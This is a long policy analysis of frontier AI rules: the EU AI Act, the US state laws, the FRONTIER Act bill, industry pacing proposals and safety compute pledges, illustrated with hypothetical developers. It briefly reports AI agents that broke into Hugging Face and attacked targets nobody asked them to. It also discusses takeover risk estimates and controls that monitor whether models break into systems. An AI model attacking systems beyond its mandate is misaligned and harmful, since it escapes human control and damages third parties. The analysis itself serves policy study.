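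The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which includes threats to safety and loss of control over the model. The provider must also test the model, partly by looking for ways to misuse it, and assess and reduce the risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties apply even if the provider releases the model under an open licence.

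A provider can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission can classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable as those above it. The presumption of systemic risk does not depend on revenue, so a company with no income has the same duties as Google if it trains a large enough model.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025 to help companies comply. Under the Code, small and medium-sized companies can comply in simpler ways, in proportion to their size, but they still have to assess and reduce systemic risks.

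The Code also lets a developer do less, for instance by skipping outside evaluation, if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one. Company safety policies have similar clauses about rivals, but under the Code the earlier model must pose only acceptable risks, and the developer must know enough about it to compare the two. So a developer can't use a rival's dangerous model to justify releasing another.

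### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies start from another company's model and train it further. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, such a company becomes a provider itself if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances.

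The one-third rule is a guide to whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the legal test described in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The rule applies only to companies other than the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that when the original developer trains its own model further, the result still counts as the same model, however much compute the developer uses.

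A developer that becomes a provider by modifying another company's model usually has to document only its own changes. But if the original is a systemic-risk model, the developer takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the European Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

This rule comes closer than any other in these laws to the small-share argument. A company that modifies a model usually avoids a provider's duties unless it uses more than a third of the original model's compute, which is more than a quarter of the combined total. But that share is a poor measure of danger, because a company can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model with very little compute.

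The rule also allows more modification as models grow. If the original model took 3×10²⁶ FLOP, another company could use 9×10²⁵ FLOP to modify it and stay below a third of the original compute. The company would need only about a ninth of the compute used for that modification to bring a new model of its own to the systemic-risk threshold.

### What Europe enforces in December 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers have longer to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as employment decisions, but left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

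According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 million could be fined more than a third of it, whereas one with €60 billion could be fined at most 3 percent. The Commission can impose less than the maximum, but small companies don't automatically get a reduction.

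The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One, about safety, security and outside evaluation, reportedly went to some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, and no fine seems to have followed by early December.

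Enforcement may remain limited for some time. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face from a company blog post.

### Three state laws with two tiers

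The American state laws are very similar. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is better known as SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* began as SB 315.

All three use "frontier developer" for anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, even if better models have since overtaken it. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's law originally applied only to models whose compute had cost more than $100 million, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After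 Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopted California's definition of a covered model.

With each new model, every frontier developer must publish a short report that includes the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control that injures someone, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid it from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers.

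A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it tests for dangerous abilities, reduces the risks and protects unreleased models from theft. Its model reports must summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. It must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
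|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for large developers | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| Large developers pay the regulator's costs | No | Yes | Yes |

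Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as elsewhere in the country.

The fines in the table apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hid a serious incident would break all three laws, yet none of them sets a fine for this. Other laws might still apply, but the smaller developer's reporting duty is much weaker than it first appears.

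Even for large developers, the states mostly let the company decide what goes in its framework. Some companies' policies let them weaken safeguards when a rival has weaker ones. The statutes make no such exception themselves, but they require a company to follow its own framework. A company that published such a clause could weaken its safeguards under that clause and still comply with its framework.

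### The proposed federal tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would replace the two state tiers with three. It would keep the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the lowest tier and add spending tests for the others. It would count revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending | Main duties added at this tier |
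|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | A report on each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in spending | A published framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | Over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The outside organisation would check whether a company follows its own framework, and would also judge whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh what remains. A company that had written itself a generous clause about rivals would therefore still have to persuade the organisation that the result was acceptable.

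According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model, regardless of the developer's tier, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. Unlike the state laws, the bill would also allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for small frontier developers that break the reporting rules.

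The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It doesn't appear to have become law, so the state laws still apply. The bill would override them on transparency, audits and incident reports if it became law.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objects to the bill permanently overriding the states. He fears that if the new Commerce Department official in charge didn't want to enforce the law, nobody else could. This slightly overstates the problem, because state attorneys general could opt in and sue for fines under the bill. But the independent assessments would still depend on the official licensing assessors.

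### Four developers under both systems

The table shows how differently the two systems apply to four invented companies. It assumes that all four offer their models in the EU and in the three states, and that all the state duties have taken effect.

- The giant trains a model with 5×10²⁶ FLOP and has $60 billion in yearly revenue. It has spent far more than $10 billion on AI development in three years.
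- The start-up trains a model with 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP but has only $40 million in yearly revenue. Investors have covered most of the $1.5 billion that it spent on AI development in three years.
- The mid-sized developer trains a model with 4×10²⁵ FLOP and has $2 billion in yearly revenue.
- The modifier takes a model that another company trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP and spends 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP on changing it.

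| Developer | EU AI Act | State laws | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | All systemic-risk duties | All duties, with fines | Highest tier |
| Start-up | All systemic-risk duties | Basic duties, without fines | Middle tier |
| Mid-sized developer | All systemic-risk duties | None | None |
| Modifier | All systemic-risk duties | None | None |

The modifier becomes a provider in Europe because it used 1.2×10²⁵ operations, more than a third of the 3×10²⁵ used to train the original model. If it had used 0.9×10²⁵, it would probably have avoided the duties. If it didn't know how much compute the original took, its limit would be about 0.33×10²⁵, and it would be well over. In the United States, the combined total of 4.2×10²⁵ is less than half the threshold, so it doesn't matter how the two companies divided the work.

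Because the American compute threshold is ten times higher than the European one, the mid-sized developer's model falls below it. The developer therefore doesn't count as large, even though it earns four times the revenue required. The start-up's model meets the compute threshold, but its revenue is too low for it to count as large.

However, the start-up can spend $1.5 billion on AI, so it could afford to write a safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be in the middle tier, because its spending and its $120 million in revenue over three years both exceed the thresholds. A developer that had spent the same amount but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, because it must meet both thresholds to move up. A company that kept its best model for its own research might be in that position.

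The giant has the most duties everywhere, but the state fines would barely affect it, because a $1 million fine equals about nine minutes of its $60 billion annual revenue.

### Why a rival's size doesn't lower the floor

Europe and the three states impose the same duties on every company that meets their fixed thresholds, regardless of its rivals' size. A government could instead set a total amount of safety work and assign each developer a percentage of it, which would shrink as the developer's rivals grew.

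Suppose A, B, C and D from the earlier examples train models with 2×10²⁷, 1.2×10²⁷, 6×10²⁶ and 2×10²⁶ FLOP. Their shares are still 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent, and all four exceed both the European and the American compute thresholds. If A trains a model with ten times as much compute, D's share falls from 5 percent to less than 1 percent, but D's duties stay the same. They would also stay the same if the other three developers closed and D's share rose to 100 percent.

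The state laws also prevent D from counting its model as less dangerous because rivals' models already provide the same information. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model needn't be the main cause. The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form, unless the source is another AI model of this kind. D can therefore cite a chemistry textbook but not A's model. Anthropic's 2023 policy had the same rule.

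The FRONTIER Act is less clear on this point. It has the same exclusion, but its weapons clause covers only assistance "that is not publicly available". If a rival had released an open-weight model that gave such help, D could argue that the help was already public. Congress could prevent this by repeating in that clause that help from other AI models doesn't count.

New York's law doesn't prevent a large developer from arguing that another person or company "may be responsible" for a harm. But this concerns only blame after something has gone wrong, and doesn't excuse the developer from preparing its framework or filing its incident reports beforehand.

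These laws divide only the regulator's running costs among developers. New York and Illinois charge each large frontier developer a pro rata share, without specifying whether shares are based on revenue, compute or something else. If the costs were $10 million and New York split them among A, B, C and D by compute, A would pay $5 million and D $500,000. Under an equal split, each would pay $2.5 million. D has a reasonable case for paying less, as it does with a common fund for safety research.

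A fixed compute threshold can become relative if lawmakers keep changing it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions so that they cover models and developers at the frontier. If California raised its threshold fivefold each year to keep pace with the largest models, it would reach 5×10²⁶ after one year, and D's model at 2×10²⁶ would fall below it. D would then have fewer obligations because A had grown, even though D's model would be as dangerous as before.

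The FRONTIER Act has a better standard for updates, which would require the official to set the thresholds so that they cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. But the official could only raise the thresholds, so if better algorithms made a 5×10²⁵ FLOP model dangerous, Congress would have to lower the compute threshold.

### Whether to exempt small firms

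Lawmakers exempt small firms mainly because of the cost of compliance. The office of Rep. Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, argues that tying the duties to large AI investments lets smaller innovators build new technology instead of dealing with red tape. Some compliance work does cost about the same for every company. As an invented example, if a framework, tests and an audit cost $3 million a year, a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend 7.5 percent of it on them, while a company with $60 billion would spend 0.005 percent.

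However, the start-up's revenue understates what it can afford. Over three years, these duties would cost it $9 million, or 0.6 percent of the $1.5 billion it spent on AI development. Regulators can also make compliance cheaper by offering standard forms or shared tests, as the European Code partly does with its simpler terms. That seems better than exempting a company from planning for the dangers of a model that may be as capable as the giant's.

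Another argument for exemptions is that expensive rules protect large companies from competition. This is a real concern when rules apply to thousands of firms, but a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP already excludes nearly all of them. A revenue exemption above that threshold helps only companies that can pay for a very large training run. Economic models of racing also suggest that more competitors may not make AI safer.

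California's lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they acknowledged in the same law that these companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which is the main argument against exempting them. That risk may come soon, because at the rates of algorithmic progress that Pilz and colleagues cite, the mid-sized developer at 4×10²⁵ FLOP could match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP 13 to 33 months earlier.

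A supporter of high thresholds could reply that a lower threshold would cover many harmless models and take up the time of a regulator with a few dozen staff. The EU's power to add individual models below the threshold is a reasonable compromise, if the Commission notices those models in time. The three states lack that power and would have to change their laws to do the same.

Revenue tests also take effect late, because a model earns revenue only after release. A company that sold its first model in January 2027 and earned $5 billion that year wouldn't count as large under the state laws until January 2028. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate federal bill that tests a model's past revenue. He argues that a new model would start outside the law even though its first day is the most dangerous. The FRONTIER Act reduces the delay by recalculating every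 month, but a developer still has 90 days to comply with the main duties after it first qualifies. However, a company can know its past revenue for certain, whereas it could easily understate a forecast. A test based on spending before release would avoid both the delay and the need for a forecast.

Companies might also stay below a threshold by splitting revenue or training between them. The state laws count affiliates together, which prevents the simplest version, where a developer moves its revenue to a sister company. They deal less well with split training. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 8×10²⁵ FLOP, and an unrelated company downloads it and adds another 8×10²⁵. The resulting model has taken 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the threshold. But California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used more compute than the threshold, and neither company seems to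 have done so. New York and Illinois count a group "acting in concert" as one person, which should cover a deliberate arrangement but probably not a stranger's download.

European law handles that case better, because the first company is already above 10²⁵ FLOP and the second has used far more than a third of the original compute. But if three companies each added 30 percent of the original compute in turn, the final model would have taken 1.9 times the original compute without any of them passing the one-third threshold. The Commission could still treat one of them as a provider, because the one-third rule is only a guide to whether the model has changed significantly.

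Lawmakers could close the gap by counting all the compute behind a model, whoever paid for it, and assigning the duties to whoever releases the final version. But that would also classify a shop that fine-tunes a frontier model to answer customers' questions as a frontier developer. A better rule would probably depend on whether the change added a dangerous ability or removed a safeguard, although regulators would find that harder to measure than compute.

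## Plans to slow the whole industry together

European and state lawmakers have made developers assess their models and report incidents, but they haven't limited how fast a company may improve its models. In the second half of 2026, several people proposed such limits for the whole industry. Some of these plans would help companies with a small share of compute catch up with larger competitors, while others would put them further behind.

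### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to slow down together. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, and that companies could gain that time without halting training. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the call the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

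The plan has three steps, which Amodei would allow in any order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone and wants governments to make the others match it.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
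3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Only the third step would apply to a Chinese developer. Within the United States, Amodei thinks a law would work better than a voluntary pact because it would cover all American frontier companies, including the unwilling ones, a reason quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. The duties, as he states them, don't vary with a company's share of compute.

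In November Amodei added five principles for legislation. The first would have companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Under the second, government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model. The third would require all frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators. The fourth would set a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. The fifth would pace frontier development, and Amodei favours doing this by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds before safety and security have improved to match.

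The speed limit would be the wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. It would work like Anthropic's own 14-day rule and apply to any frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities". The wording is unclear about which earlier models a new one is compared with. Suppose D is six months behind A and the wait is 75 days. If the rule covers only models that are better than any before them, A has to wait but D doesn't. A can use its new model for research after 75 days, and D has an equally good one three and a half months after that, instead of six months. If the rule covers any model much better than the same company's last one, both wait and D stays six months behind.

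Amodei would assign liability by fault, not size. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that companies should answer for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed the new law. Neither D's small share of compute nor A's large one would by itself change its liability. Mowshowitz agrees, but he doubts that the rules on testing and risk reports would have much force. He thinks xAI or Meta could easily write a report that met the requirements without taking them seriously.

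The evaluators have critics too. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can fine the banks. An evaluator who works beside much better paid Anthropic staff will also eventually apply to join them. These are good reasons to make step one a legal duty, which Amodei also wants, and to have someone other than the company pay the evaluators.

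### Minimum shares of compute

The AI Futures Project had published a more detailed scheme about a week after the July letter from employees of frontier companies. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options:

- **Pause.** For a limited time, companies stop improving their models. They could, for instance, have to spend all their compute on serving outside customers.
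- **Minimum shares.** Each company spends at least 70 percent of its compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
- **Older models only.** Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **Risk ceiling.** Outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government keeps it below a limit such as 1 percent a month.

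The group would begin with the pause, or skip it if the danger is far enough away, and then choose either the minimum shares or the rule about older models. It considers the risk ceiling the best of the four proposals if assessors carry it out well, but also the easiest for a hostile government to abuse. The compute rules would apply equally to all frontier companies, so a government couldn't use them to single out one it disliked. The four proposals include no separate rule for American companies behind the leaders.

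The same percentages could burden some companies more than others. A probably has enough customers to use 70 percent of its chips. D has a weaker model and fewer buyers, so it might have to cut its prices sharply, give the service away or leave chips idle. But D would gain from the other companies' research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent of compute set aside for safety research, so that nobody profits by passing off other work as safety work. If research output is roughly proportional to compute, D could read ten times as much research from A as it published.

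The rule about older models would help D even more. If D is six months behind A, a nine-month-old model from A is about as good as the one D finished three months ago. If A sold access to its old model, both developers would use it for research, and D's tools would get worse by only three months' progress, compared with nine for A's.

In the worked example that Gan borrowed, the group thinks the risk ceiling could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that comes to a risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each company over 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 40 percent). The group calls the figure enormously high, and contrasts it with the one-in-a-billion limit per flight hour that American regulators set for catastrophic failures in aircraft.

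But each company gets the same allowance, whatever its size. If a fourth company, D, joined and used its full 1 percent a month, the total risk over 17 months would rise to about 50 percent. D would have a quarter of the permitted risk with a twentieth of the compute. The government could instead fix the total at 3 percent a month and divide it in proportion to compute, which would give D 0.15 percent and A 1.5 percent. A fixed total seems safer because newcomers couldn't raise it, but dividing it by compute would reward A for having bought the most chips.

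In November, two members of the group, Larsen and Dean (2026), narrowed the scheme to a single cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and the share used for capabilities research would be limited. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year, but they think even that is most likely too little to prevent a takeover.

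A percentage cap on compute works only if someone knows the total, so companies would have to log everything they run on their chips. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. With access to the logs, regulators would no longer have to infer Anthropic's compute from a rival's memo to investors.

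Developers would also need to agree on what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. However, they exclude activities that need little compute. This could favour a company like D if its advantage lies in its ideas, since coming up with ideas takes little compute, though testing them at scale would still count.

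### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a much weaker agreement on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI.) The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

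1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks those controls and sees that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the others.

The Accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development and no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method, although the companies promised to meet regularly and develop shared standards.

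The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord's underlying principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signers also committed to the controls whether or not a law requires them. If D signed, it would have to apply the same four layers of controls as A and couldn't excuse a missing audit by pointing to A's larger share of compute. In that respect, the Accord is stricter than the company policies that let a developer weaken its safeguards when a rival does.

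The same principle leaves out the danger of the race itself. All six companies could pass their own audits while each hurried because of the other five, and no signer took responsibility for that. The Accord also covers only its signers. Amazon, which develops Ergo, didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

### The companies behind the leaders

Smaller developers objected to the plans for a slowdown within days of Amodei's first essay. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, an NPR report from September, quotes three of them. David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and says that whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market after an industry-wide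 freeze. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, says a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the few companies that already have the most compute, money and customers. Perplexity says people should be sceptical when a company asks for regulation that protects its own position.

Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, told NPR that smaller companies would have to sell themselves to a leader or close if they couldn't compete on quality. Karpf adds that Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so the rules would cost Anthropic less than they would cost its rivals.

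These points about competition are serious, but they don't show that the smaller companies can safely be left alone. If Bellamy is right about the six months, his institute will soon have a model like the ones that prompted the leaders to slow down. Frosst mainly objects to a private agreement that covers everyone, and that objection wouldn't apply to a public law that took effect only above a certain level of capability.

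The word "freeze" also overstates what Amodei proposes. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes a pause from pacing, which means choosing a speed and adjusting it as conditions change. But he admits that nobody has settled how pacing would work, so opponents can accuse its supporters of wanting almost anything. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, use the worry about competition to judge proposed measures. They would reject any measure that systematically disadvantages more cautious developers, or that sets up a regulator likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

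Rules that move compute from research to serving customers could fail that test in a way the smaller companies didn't mention. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. If A has 50 units of compute and makes the same change, its capacity to serve customers grows from 9.5 units to 25.5. That increase of 16 units is more than C's total of 15. A would presumably lower its prices to fill the new capacity, which would benefit the public but hurt C and D.

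### Agreements and antitrust law

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, WKAR reports. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that their paid subscriptions will improve more slowly as a result. Smaller companies have a different fear, since one like Cohere would lose if every company's products stopped improving and the leaders kept their customers.

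The law firm Holland & Knight warns that under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law that protects joint research gives only partial protection. According to an article in the legal publication Lawfare, even uncertainty about the law discourages companies from working together on safety, and policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly.

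Antitrust law therefore gives D, like A and B, a reasonable ground for staying out of a private pact. It also makes it hard for D to justify insisting that the larger companies agree on a slowdown before it acts, because they may be unable to agree lawfully without the government. The law doesn't stop a company from deciding on its own to test its models or delay a release.

### China as the follower

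Many American opponents of a slowdown point to China, just as D points to A. Trump wrote that only China was happy about the fear of AI. But Susan Rice, a national security adviser under President Obama, wants the American and Chinese governments to negotiate a freeze on new models until both can be sure of controlling them. Amodei would accept a global agreement only if the parties could verify it completely, or if it was so limited that cheating wouldn't threaten a country's survival. So far the American and Chinese governments have a hotline for AI incidents but no agreement on how fast to develop AI.

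Without such an agreement, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She suspects that the answer in practice is always "larger". If nobody can say how large a lead is enough, insisting on one before slowing down has much the same effect as refusing to slow down, and a company could use this excuse as easily as a country.

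Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers would slow down too, whether or not they wanted to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind another to save effort. They distill American models, copy proven methods, and buy training data months after American developers do, at a much lower price. Building on the Institute for Progress's estimate, ChinaTalk thinks this help roughly halves a gap with American developers that would otherwise be 13 or 14 months. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy during that time, and the gap might hardly change.

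A deep cut in American research is riskier. ChinaTalk expects it to use up part of America's lead but not all, because each step in capability needs several times more compute than the last and China is short of chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American development halted completely, China would need about a year to catch up. This is longer than the present gap because much of China's progress depends on American progress. But Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, which would probably require a deal with China.

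The claim that others will carry on is partly true of followers when the leader slows. They would continue, but more slowly, because they copy the leader. If D stops instead, its rivals would slow less, because A has little to copy from D.

### Who gains ground under four rules

Suppose developers A, B, C and D have 50, 30, 15 and 5 units of compute, and each normally uses 60 percent of its compute each year to make its models more capable. Suppose also that research speed grows with the square root of the compute used, which is close to Parrack's estimate of diminishing returns.

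The table shows how far each developer gets in a year, measured in months of A's normal progress. The last three rules each leave the industry with 15 units for research instead of 60.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | D's gap behind A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 12.0 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 3.8 | Grows by 8.2 |
| Everyone stops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stays the same |
| Everyone cuts research by 75% | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.9 | Grows by 4.1 |
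| Nobody may use more than 4 units for research | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.8 | Grows by 0.6 |
| Only companies with over 20 units of compute cut research, by 94% | 3.0 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 3.8 | Shrinks by 0.8 |

If progress depended only on research compute, D would lose the most ground with no rule, and a complete stop would protect it. Bellamy's objection makes sense only because real followers also copy the leaders, and so keep up far better than in the first row. A freeze would take away D's chance of catching up only if D was already gaining on the leaders. It would also prevent D from overtaking them with one very good idea.

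An equal percentage cut probably favors larger developers, because a large training run has a minimum size. If a competitive model takes 2 units, A, with 7.5 units a year for research after the cut, can train one in about three months. D, with 0.75, would need nearly three years, up from eight months before the cut. Larsen and Dean's 15 percent cap would have exactly this effect on these four companies, unless D could rent extra research compute outside the cap or build on somebody else's model.

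Under the equal absolute cap, A gives up 87 percent of its research and C gives up 56 percent. D gives up nothing while it is small, but it can't overtake the others, because the same limit applies to it once it grows. This seems the fairest of the four rules to a small developer that accepts it has duties. The cap's main weakness is that A could finance several new companies, each allowed its own 4 units. Regulators would have to count such companies together, and even independent newcomers would add to the total.

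The exemption for smaller companies is the only rule in the table that lets D gain on A, and C gains far more. C does three times as much research as A and B together and advances 3.6 months further than A. If C started the year less than 3.6 months behind A, it ends the year ahead, and it has no duty to slow down until it owns more than 20 units. C's smaller size does not make its safeguards any better than A's. Because C and D are exempt, A and B must cut their research by 94 percent instead of 75 percent to reach the same total.

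Amodei's thresholds would instead exempt companies by capability. A would stop at the threshold until its safety measures were good enough, while D could continue until it reached the threshold too, closing the whole gap. That is reasonable if the danger begins above the threshold. But if models just below it can already help someone build a weapon, the rule would lead to four such models instead of one.

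### The climate principle

Exempting the smaller developers resembles the way governments first applied "common but differentiated responsibilities" to the climate. Under this principle every country must act, but those that are richer and did more to cause the problem must do more. Governments wrote it into the UN climate convention of 1992, and in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 they set binding limits only for industrialised countries. The United States never ratified the protocol, partly because China had no limit, and China's emissions later passed America's. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015 every country sets its own target, and richer countries are supposed to lead.

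Blomquist and colleagues discuss the principle for AI, but as one that applies between countries. None of the 2026 plans seems to apply it to companies, and it would fit them only in part. A poor country can argue that its people need electricity and that carbon dioxide from rich countries' old factories is still warming the planet. D wants to catch up mostly for commercial reasons, and the risk from A's old training runs doesn't accumulate the way carbon dioxide does.

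D could fairly complain, as a poor country might, that A built its lead while nobody limited its speed, and that the limits would arrive just as D was catching up. A could make up for this by paying more of the evaluators' costs, sharing its safety tools or selling D cheap access to its models. The complaint is a reason for A to help D, but not for a regulator to let D release a model it would block A from releasing.

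## Pledges of compute and money for safety research

A developer can help other developers by publishing its safety research. Because any developer can use a published method without paying for the research, each has a reason to leave the work to the others. OpenAI made the best-known promise to do it anyway.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. OpenAI planned to share the results widely and saw helping to make other companies' models safe as an important part of the work. The team's work would be in addition to OpenAI's existing work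 on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

OpenAI promised 20 percent of only the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of its total as it acquired more. If OpenAI had 100 units at that point and its compute tripled every year, it would have 2,700 units by July 2026, and the 20 it had promised would be 0.7 percent of them.

A source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said OpenAI also never told the team how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first with most of the total in the last year. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips, and the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25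 people in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

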